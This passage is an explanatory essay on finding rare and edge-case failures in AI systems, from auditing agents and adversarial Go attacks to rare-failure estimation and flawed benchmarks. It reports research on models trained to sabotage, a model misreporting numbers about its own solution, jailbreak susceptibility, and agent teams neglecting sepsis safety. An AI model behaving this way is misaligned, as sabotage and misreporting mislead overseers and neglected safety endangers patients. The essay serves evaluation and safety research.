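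Petri is best suited to discovering unexpected behaviour. Once a tester knows which behaviour to look for, Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) generates many scenarios for it and measures how often and how severely it occurs. The researchers published results for four behaviours on 16 models and report that Bloom's scores correlate strongly with their own labels. The frequencies apply only to Bloom's scenarios, not to real use.

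Other auditors are trained to search. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has trained "investigator agents" to take a description of a behaviour and write prompts that bring it out. The investigator is rewarded when the tested model shows the behaviour, so the reward works much like a closeness score. The risk is also similar, since an investigator will learn to find the wrong cases if its reward measures the wrong thing.

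When an auditor finds nothing, researchers can test whether it would have caught a fault by planting one in a model. Gupta and colleagues found that Bloom reliably distinguished ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 study of models trained to sabotage the company, "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur". These are good reasons to take a clean audit more seriously, but a model that misbehaves openly is probably easier to catch than one that misbehaves rarely or hides it.

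Auditors can also produce false counterexamples. An auditor may distort a task, as the simulated user sometimes did in the sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues, or report the disappearance of a file that never existed. For the coding agent, the tester should therefore treat the transcript as a lead, rebuild the scenario in a real project folder and compare the files' fingerprints.

### Language models that look for confirmation

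A model that searches for failures has to generate hypotheses about their causes, and may then look mainly for evidence that supports them. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Peter Wason studied it in 1960 by telling people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a hidden rule, which they had to discover by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guessed "even numbers that go up by two" and tried only triples that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, would always be told "yes". Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was wrong.

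Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a similar game. In each of 80 games, a model saw three numbers that fitted several possible rules. It then took up to 45 turns, each time stating its guess at the rule, proposing a triple and learning whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. The researchers measured the ratio of proposals that contradicted the model's current guess to proposals that agreed with it. They tested 11 models, counting three twice because they ran those with and without written reasoning.

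All 11 models preferred confirming tests. The ratio of contradicting to confirming proposals ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so the most one-sided model proposed about seven confirming triples for each contradicting one. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. But failures had other causes too. When Qwen3-32B used written reasoning, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

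The researchers then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. For Think-in-Opposites, they told the model to pick a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. For Dual-Goal, they asked it to work out two rules at once, one for the triples that fitted and one for those that didn't. The paper reports that such instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

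Those averages match the results for just the six models that used written reasoning. In the published results for all 11 models, the average rose less, from about 32% to 39%. Among the five models without written reasoning, Dual-Goal lowered the average from 19% to 13%. Think-in-Opposites is the safer choice because it raised the success rates of ten models and left the other model's rate unchanged.

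Training can make the habit last without the special instruction. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on outputs the models had written when given the Think-in-Opposites instruction. The models got better at the number game and at a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine. They also corrected more of their wrong answers to competition mathematics problems when told of the errors. After five retries, the fine-tuned 8B model had solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 33% for the original. The improvement for the 32B model was too small to be statistically significant.

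Confirming tests are sometimes useful because they can refute a guess that is broader than the true rule, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987. If the rule is "increasing even numbers" and the guess is "increasing numbers", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets the answer "no". Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, for which contradicting tests are more useful.

The same problem could easily arise when a model writes tests for the coding agent. Suppose the agent deletes files whenever the bin is broken, and the disk also happens to be full in the first failure. A model that suspects the disk may write 50 more tests with full disks and leave the bin broken in all of them. Every deletion will seem to confirm its theory. One run with plenty of disk space would be more informative, because the theory predicts that the agent won't delete anything.

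The study did not examine test writing. Its models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind today's best, so current models may be less biased. A tester can still easily guard against this bias by asking the model to state its theory and requiring some tests for which the theory predicts the opposite result. Adding random cases also helps, because no theory guides their choice.

### Trained opponents and superhuman Go

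The most thorough searches train an attacker against one system. In a well-known example, the system is KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it searches through possible continuations before it moves. It learned largely by playing against itself, and people commonly describe its play as superhuman.

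Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) tested how well KataGo's superhuman play holds up by training opponents solely to beat it. The opponents could only make legal moves, but when choosing a move, they could query a copy of KataGo's network to predict its replies. An untrained opponent would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little, so the researchers started with earlier, weaker versions and moved to stronger ones as the opponent improved.

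The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search. These games are debatable counterexamples. KataGo lost under the computer rules the researchers had configured it to use, but human players would normally remove the opponent's hopeless stones before counting, and KataGo would then probably have won.

The researchers blocked this trick and trained again. The second opponent lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring while KataGo failed to detect the danger. It won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, although training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the opponent still won 72% of games. These wins don't rely on a scoring trick, so they are much better counterexamples.

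The opponents were generally poor players and lost to human amateurs. Yet human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the strategy also works against other programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against newly trained opponents.

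| Defence | Result against known attacks | Result against newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Adding positions from the ring attack to KataGo's training | Never lost to the original opponent | One opponent won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, and another won 56% against the May 2024 version |
| Nine rounds in which KataGo and an opponent took turns to train against each other | Lost only a few per cent of games to opponents it had trained against | One opponent won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power |
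| Replacing the type of neural network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly | Still lost to the original attack | Also lost to a ring attack |

The win rates are not directly comparable, because KataGo searched far more in some games than in others. In the 56% result it examined 65,536 positions per move, compared with 512 in the 91% and 81% results. More search made some attacks less effective. The training also gave some protection by making new attacks harder to find. But most of the new attacks that succeeded were still versions of the ring attack, with differences a human would find minor.

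A developer who repairs the coding agent could make the same mistake as someone who judged KataGo by the middle column. If the agent passes the shrunk case that once made it delete a file, it may have learned to handle that case and little else, so the developer should also search again from scratch. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, presents a newer network design that cut the measured success of the ring attack from 70% to 24%. This result calls for similar caution because they measured it on 24 games from the original attack, not against an opponent trained to beat the new design.

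In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, says he thinks the program relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups of stones but fail when a group forms a loop. Extra training examples have corrected the vast majority of positions that KataGo used to misjudge. But there are too many variations to cover, and Wu calls the underlying problem "still unsolved".

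In August 2026, the Go champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by deliberately playing senselessly, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (Ifeng, 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*). His remarks fit the earlier research, but they are weaker evidence than a published set of games.

*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. Shin began with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that Shin had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns. Shin won the second game by protecting the early lead through careful, conventional play. The result counts against the claim that KataGo would usually beat the best human under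 these conditions, but three games are a small sample, and they don't show that Shin would win without the head start.

The trained opponents refute the claims that no human can beat KataGo in an even game and that KataGo never makes a losing mistake that an amateur would avoid. They do not refute the claim that KataGo beats the best human players when those players rely on ordinary good play. The attack is surprising because KataGo is so strong in such games.

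*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses the human victories to argue that even the strongest programs aren't superhuman. This is reasonable if "superhuman" means that no human can reliably win, but many people use the word for a program's strength against ordinary opponents. The looser meaning is enough for a player who wants a training partner, but someone who bets money on KataGo against anonymous opponents needs the stricter one.

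## Why many failures appear only under unusual conditions

The Go program KataGo plays superbly against ordinary opponents but loses to a strategy that hardly any of them would try. Failures like this can occur because a model learned a rule that works only in ordinary cases, or because its training did not constrain its behaviour in unusual ones. Other failures are too rare to appear in a small sample, build up over long tasks, are hidden by averages, or occur only when several agents work together.

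### Cues that usually go with the right answer

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer rather than on what makes the answer right. David Wu describes something similar in KataGo, whose weakness he attributes to rules of thumb that fail when stones form a loop. An ordinary test rarely exposes a shortcut, because the cue accompanies the right answer about as often in the test as it did in training. To expose it, the tester needs cases where the cue accompanies a wrong answer.

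McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a set of such cases called HANS. They studied programs that take two sentences and predict whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A program could get this right by using the grammar, or by checking only that the first sentence contains every word of the second. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge, so the two methods give different answers for it.

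The researchers tested four programs that had scored well on the standard test, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. On HANS, the programs almost always answered correctly when the shortcut gave the right answer. When the shortcut gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The training data favoured the shortcut. In 2,419 training pairs, the first sentence contained every word of the second, and the shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 of them, or 89%. About half of the exceptions had a negation only in the first sentence, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a program could handle those with another shortcut. BERT was probably capable of doing better, since other research had found that it could tell a sentence's subject from its object. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data also made the failures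 less severe.

These programs are long out of date, but current models still take shortcuts. Kelly and colleagues traced 8% of wrong answers to familiar puzzles or false premises, which is less than 1% of all the answers they collected. That overall figure probably understates the risk for questions with a well-known version that a model could fall back on, because many of their questions have none.

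### Training that leaves unusual cases to chance

Underspecification means that many different models would do equally well on the training data and the ordinary test, so which one training produces depends partly on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, demonstrated this by training an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training.

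The copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped, because the researchers found no clear relationship between a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs and its accuracy on damaged ones. The spread depended on the kind of damage, and changing the brightness made it only about three times as large as on ordinary photographs.

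A similar problem appeared in a program that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten versions of the program varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A hospital with that camera could therefore get a better or worse version by luck, and the standard test would not show which it had.

Shortcuts and underspecification can be hard to tell apart when only one model is examined. D'Amour and colleagues cite a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. Using the marks improved the program's score on ordinary tests, so any well-trained copy would probably use them too. By contrast, if the cause is underspecification, some copies should fail much more often than others.

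McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on the same sentence pairs. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On HANS sentences that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The earlier HANS study had tested only one copy on such swaps, so its result of 0% was partly bad luck. The training data encouraged the shortcut of judging sentences by their shared words, but the copies relied on it to different degrees.

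More recent language models show the same sensitivity to chance. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds agree more reliably on common words than on rare ones, as one would expect if training leaves more freedom in rare cases. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that small models with the same data and safety training had noticeably different weak points when their initial training used different seeds. A retrained model may therefore lose some of the old model's weaknesses and gain new ones.

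### Failures too rare for the sample

Some failures stay hidden only because nobody has run the system often enough. If a failure has probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing the failure in a thousand runs is only about 9.5%.

| Probability of failure in each run | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Average failures in 1 million uses |
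|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.99% | About 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | About 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | About 3 million | 1 |

The same arithmetic makes it hard to show that a fix has worked. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that 2,000 runs of a coding model typically produce none of the failures it studies, either before or after training meant to make the code more secure. Comparing the two sets of runs therefore doesn't show whether the training helped.

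A failure can be rare because the situation that triggers it is rare, or because the model only occasionally responds badly to an ordinary input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied the second kind. They gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate under the first method but a 64% rate under the second, so models that look equally safe when tested once per request can differ over many samples.

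A judge model labelled these replies. If it wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 safe replies, about 63% of the requests would appear to have a harmful reply among their 10,000, even if none did. The figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 18%, so the judge must have made such mistakes less often on Olmo's replies. These mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain most of Llama's 74%, unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's replies.

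Angell and colleagues also showed how to estimate the rate of a rare failure without waiting for it to appear in ordinary sampling. They alter the model's internal calculations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered copy, and correct for the alteration. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the altered copy as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. In an invented example, 40 such replies in 500 samples would give an estimated rate of 40 ÷ 500 ÷ 1,000, or 8 in 100,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. It requires access to the model's internal calculations and probabilities, which people using a chatbot through its website don't have.

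In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how likely the riskiest request is to produce an unwanted behaviour when far more people use the model. For each test request, they estimate the probability *p* of the behaviour, even if it never appeared in testing, and convert it into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the riskiest requests, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, so it can't account for an entirely new kind of trigger.

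### Small errors over many steps

A failure can be rare at each step and still common over a whole task. Suppose an agent has a 99.5% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task. It will complete about 95% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of 200-step tasks. To complete 95% of the 200-step tasks, it could make only about one mistake in 3,900 steps. A tester who uses only short tasks would therefore overestimate how often the agent completes long ones.

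Real steps are seldom independent, and agents can sometimes recover. If this imaginary agent noticed and repaired half its mistakes, it would complete about 61% of the long tasks. It could complete even more if its mistakes were clustered. If it made mistakes in 5% of steps on one task in ten and none on the others, it would still get 99.5% of steps right on average. But it would complete about 90% of the long tasks, and all its failures would be among the error-prone ones. Testers can't distinguish these cases from average step accuracy alone, so the long tasks need testing too.

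### Averages that hide the floor

Humanity's First Exam, a test of 544 easy questions by Kelly and colleagues, shows how much difference clustering can make. To meet its strict standard, a model must answer each of the four variants in a group of questions correctly four times, giving 16 correct answers per group. The researchers call this consistent performance the model's reliability floor.

The five best models met that standard in only 86% of groups on average, though they were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They were nearly always able to answer correctly, since each model's estimated chance of at least one correct answer in 16 rounded to 100%.

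Yet 86% is much better than it would be if mistakes were equally likely on every answer. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If each answer independently had that chance of being right, all 16 would be right in about 70% of groups, but the measured figure was 92.4%. The model must therefore have made many of its mistakes on the same few questions. Asking again can catch an occasional slip, but it does little for a question the model nearly always gets wrong.

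A floor averaged over many kinds of question can conceal a weakness in one of them. Gemini 4 Carbon met the standard in 80.5% of groups overall, but in 97.5% of those on mathematics and following procedures and only 69.9% of those on images. The weakest area also depended on reasoning effort. When the researchers switched the model from high to low effort, the mathematics figure fell to 55.1%, while the image figure fell only to 66.8%. Someone who tested the model only at high effort would have warned users about images and missed the greater weakness in mathematics at low effort.

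Testers also cannot find such weaknesses by asking which questions seem hard to people. Human volunteers did best on the image questions, where the models did worst. Across 19 question types, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated.

### Conditions that exist only in teams

Tests of a single agent leave out interactions between agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of agents, made up of a manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

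The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even if it discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to compromise.

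Programs written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs written by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The second job was to build a news recommender that had to balance avoiding misinformation against attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that job, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good team result on one job was therefore a poor predictor of how teams of the same model would do on another.

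The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts, and it found that teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to repair it when they did notice. Averaged over the models, the single agents' programs caught 24 points more of the sepsis cases than the teams' programs. Adjusting statistically for those behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

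This is suggestive, but the model that labelled the transcripts knew each run's final result before reading them, which may have influenced its labels. The behaviours also explained much less of the gap on the news job. Changing how the teams worked provided more direct evidence. Group chats and reviews of one another's work didn't reliably help. Making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety and having the manager write down safety requirements first, together, brought every model's teams back to single-agent levels on the sepsis job. On the news job, the same changes nearly closed the gap for every model except Opus 4.6.

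All the models came from Anthropic. The goals conflicted by design, so a lower safety score reflects a different compromise rather than a broken instruction. The results are still evidence against assuming that a model will make the same compromise in a team as it does alone. A developer who has tested only single agents should limit any claims to single agents.

### Waymo on the freeway

In November 2026, two apparently conflicting reports appeared about Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, which found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

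California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that cars had repeatedly driven into roadworks and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets.

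Both the company and the state could be right, because they were addressing different claims. The 82% figure is about how often people get hurt, averaged over all kinds of driving. The state's decision concerned how the cars behave on freeways, especially around roadworks. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the incidents, so they would not have counted as injury crashes even if the analysis had run until November. If closures make up a tiny share of all miles, cars could handle every one badly without much effect on the average.

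Three cars entering one closure is also more worrying than three unrelated mistakes by human drivers, because if the cars run the same software, a fault in how it recognises closures could affect any car that meets one. The restriction fits this evidence because it covers freeways but not Waymo's city service. To rebut the state's finding, Waymo would need evidence about freeway closures rather than more miles of ordinary driving.

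### Are edge failures contrived?

A developer might object that a tester who looks for failures will always find some, often in situations that no customer would ever meet. Good evidence shows that such cases can mislead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting how new OpenAI models would behave after release. One used real prompts selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The other took ordinary ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply.

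The researchers studied kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Predictions of whether the frequency would rise or fall were right in 92% of cases when based on ordinary conversations, but in only 54% when based on the selected prompts, barely better than chance. So it is a mistake to present an edge failure as a sign of how often a system misbehaves. It is also a mistake to quote scores from Humanity's First Exam as error rates for everyday questions, because the exam includes only questions that some earlier model had got wrong.

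Testing on ordinary conversations is not enough either. For GPT-5.4, predictions from simulated conversations were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate of misbehaviour would stay the same as for the previous model. They also underestimated one kind of misbehaviour by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation didn't fully match the real service. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to use other tests for rare, serious failures.

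Whether an unusual case counts against a claim depends first on how the claim is worded. If a developer says that a system never does something, one valid case within the claim's scope refutes it, however odd the case is. Testing a claim about how a system works may require contrived cases. For example, researchers couldn't tell whether BERT was using grammar or matching words by testing it on sentences where both methods gave the same answer. They needed sentences where the answers differed, and these were ordinary English. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, similarly used forced choices between two legitimate principles and found many contradictions in the written rules that developers train their models to follow. Those contradictions are faults in the rules even if users seldom run into them.

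For a claim about a rate, what matters is **how often the condition occurs in use**. The expected number of failures from one condition is:

failures = uses × share of uses with the condition × failure rate under the condition

Suppose an assistant handles 10 million requests a day, one request in 100,000 meets an unusual condition, and the assistant fails on 30% of those. That makes 30 failures a day. A stress test measures only the 30% failure rate, so the tester has to find out how often the condition occurs from records of real use. If it occurs in only one request in 10 billion, the same test result implies about one failure in nine years. Whether 30 failures a day are acceptable depends on their severity, since 30 misspelt names matter far less than 30 wrong doses of medicine.

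Past frequency is a poor guide if someone can cause the condition deliberately. The ring strategy against KataGo was probably very rare in ordinary games, but people who learned it could use it whenever they liked. Similarly, if an ordinary request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, a person who automates 10,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. Past frequency is still the right guide for a fault that occurs only when two of the company's own servers fail together, provided outsiders can't cause it.

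## Checking the test itself: false failures and false passes

Unusual test cases expose faults in AI systems, but they often contain mistakes themselves because few people have tried them before. A false failure is a result that seems to refute a claim but comes from a mistake in the test. A false pass is a pass that the test would have given even if the claim were false.

### A checklist for an apparent counterexample

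A tester who finds an apparent counterexample can check it in this order:

1. Run the same case several more times and record how often the failure recurs. A clean rerun doesn't cancel a real violation, and a faulty question can fail every time.
2. Confirm that the task is possible and clearly stated. The best evidence is a worked solution that passes the test's own checker. An impossible task is fair only if the test accepts "this is impossible" as the right answer.
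3. Confirm that the case falls within the claim, using the scope written down before the first run.
4. Read the output and decide by hand whether the oracle was right. In the study by Moshood and colleagues, most of the failures that judge models flagged were false alarms.
5. Look for limits that the test setup imposed, such as a cap on the length of answers, a time limit, a missing tool, or a program that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format.
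6. Repair the fault and rerun the whole set, because the same fault may have affected cases that passed.

Reading outputs by hand can also confirm a failure that looked like a grader error. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of whether Claude Fable 5.2 takes forbidden shortcuts. The grader flagged some runs in which the model seemed to describe its solution honestly, which looked like a bug in the grader. The flags were correct, because the numbers in the description differed from those in the code by enough to matter.

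### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that a tester can make larger without changing the basic rules. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. The paper reported failures that started a long argument about whether the models or the tests were to blame.

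| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space. | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. | 11 trips for 3 pairs |
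| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack. | Depends on the arrangement |

The researchers analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then fell to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. The models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, although the length limit allowed much more. Giving them a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help.

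Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise beyond a certain level of complexity. *A knockout blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented their paper as further evidence that even the newest reasoning models could not reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem they had been trained on.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test was at fault. The clearest fault was in River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The original paper included such cases and counted them as failures, so a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero, the same as one that proposed an illegal trip. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these cases, but they point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

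Lawsen also blamed limits on the length of answers. At about ten tokens per move, the list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the list for 13 about 82,000. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had a limit of 64,000, so they could not have written out a solution for 13 disks. The revised paper leaves out everything above 12. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and the list for eight takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen had put the limit at six or seven disks in an earlier version of the reply, wrongly assuming that the models wrote out the whole list again after each move.

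The corrected reply suggests that the models stopped early to keep their answers short, and quotes one output: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." This may explain some failures, but if a model had only stopped early, every move it listed would be correct. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and usually within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten disks.

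Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. There were too few trials for a precise estimate, and the request tests a different claim, because someone can know the method and still make a mistake while carrying out 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues compare the use of programs to a student using software in an exam on integration by hand. The program is good evidence that a model knows how to solve the puzzle, but almost no evidence that it can carry out a long procedure without help.

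Blocks World had a fault that attracted less attention. The instructions asked for the shortest solution, which can be very hard to find, but the checker accepted any correct one. A model that followed the instructions therefore had a harder task than the one the researchers scored.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, they kept each answer short by asking for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still ran into trouble at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at only four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing, so this attempt to improve the test created a new kind of failure.

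When the researchers tested River Crossing using only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved even the one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of trips work. Shojaee and colleagues had suggested that models fail at River Crossing because larger examples are scarce on the web. That can't fully explain the failures, because examples with 100 pairs must be scarcer than examples with five.

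### What the collapse shows

The failures on the Tower of Hanoi were therefore real, but they may not show that reasoning breaks down. The essay *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* criticises the Apple paper for passing over mundane explanations in favour of a more interesting one. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers a mundane explanation, that small errors build up.

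In their account, a model doing a long, repetitive task is slightly inaccurate in how it weighs the earlier tokens. The typical size of the accumulated error grows in proportion to the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token once the error passes a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length *c* and two numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, their formula reduces to:

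accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

If *r* is 1 in 10,000, an invented value, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so adding three disks would cut accuracy from 98% to about 6%. On a graph this would look like a collapse, even though the model would be working the same way throughout.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. A good fit doesn't prove that the mechanism is right, especially as they chose *r* and *q* to suit each model and task. But the mechanism would explain why supplying a method didn't help, since the mistakes would come from carrying it out. It would also explain why DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when Shojaee and colleagues set its temperature to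 zero, since the errors wouldn't come from random sampling. It doesn't explain failures on an 11-trip River Crossing well, because that puzzle is short and not very repetitive.

Newer models still show this pattern to some extent. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once the puzzles passed a certain size. They argue that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were really reasoning algorithmically, and that an abrupt drop suggests pattern matching. But their paper also shows that small errors compound over a long solution, and on the Tower of Hanoi that alone would cause an abrupt drop.

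The published checker for Checker Jumping has a fault too. The rules allow a piece to jump only over a piece of the other colour, but the checker tests only whether the middle space is occupied, so it would accept some illegal jumps.

OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, so these results are a poor guide to how many moves today's best models can write out correctly. A current model that is allowed to run code should have little trouble, because language models can easily write programs that solve such puzzles, as Raju and Netrapalli point out.

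### Wrong answer keys and faulty agent tests

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave five agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex software, got 49 right when it could search the web. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

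As models improve, errors in the answer key can account for a larger share of their apparent failures. Suppose that 5 of 100 reference answers are wrong and never match the model's answer. A model that is right 60% of the time will have about 43 answers marked wrong, of which 3 are actually right. A model that is right 98% of the time will have about 7 marked wrong, of which 5 are right.

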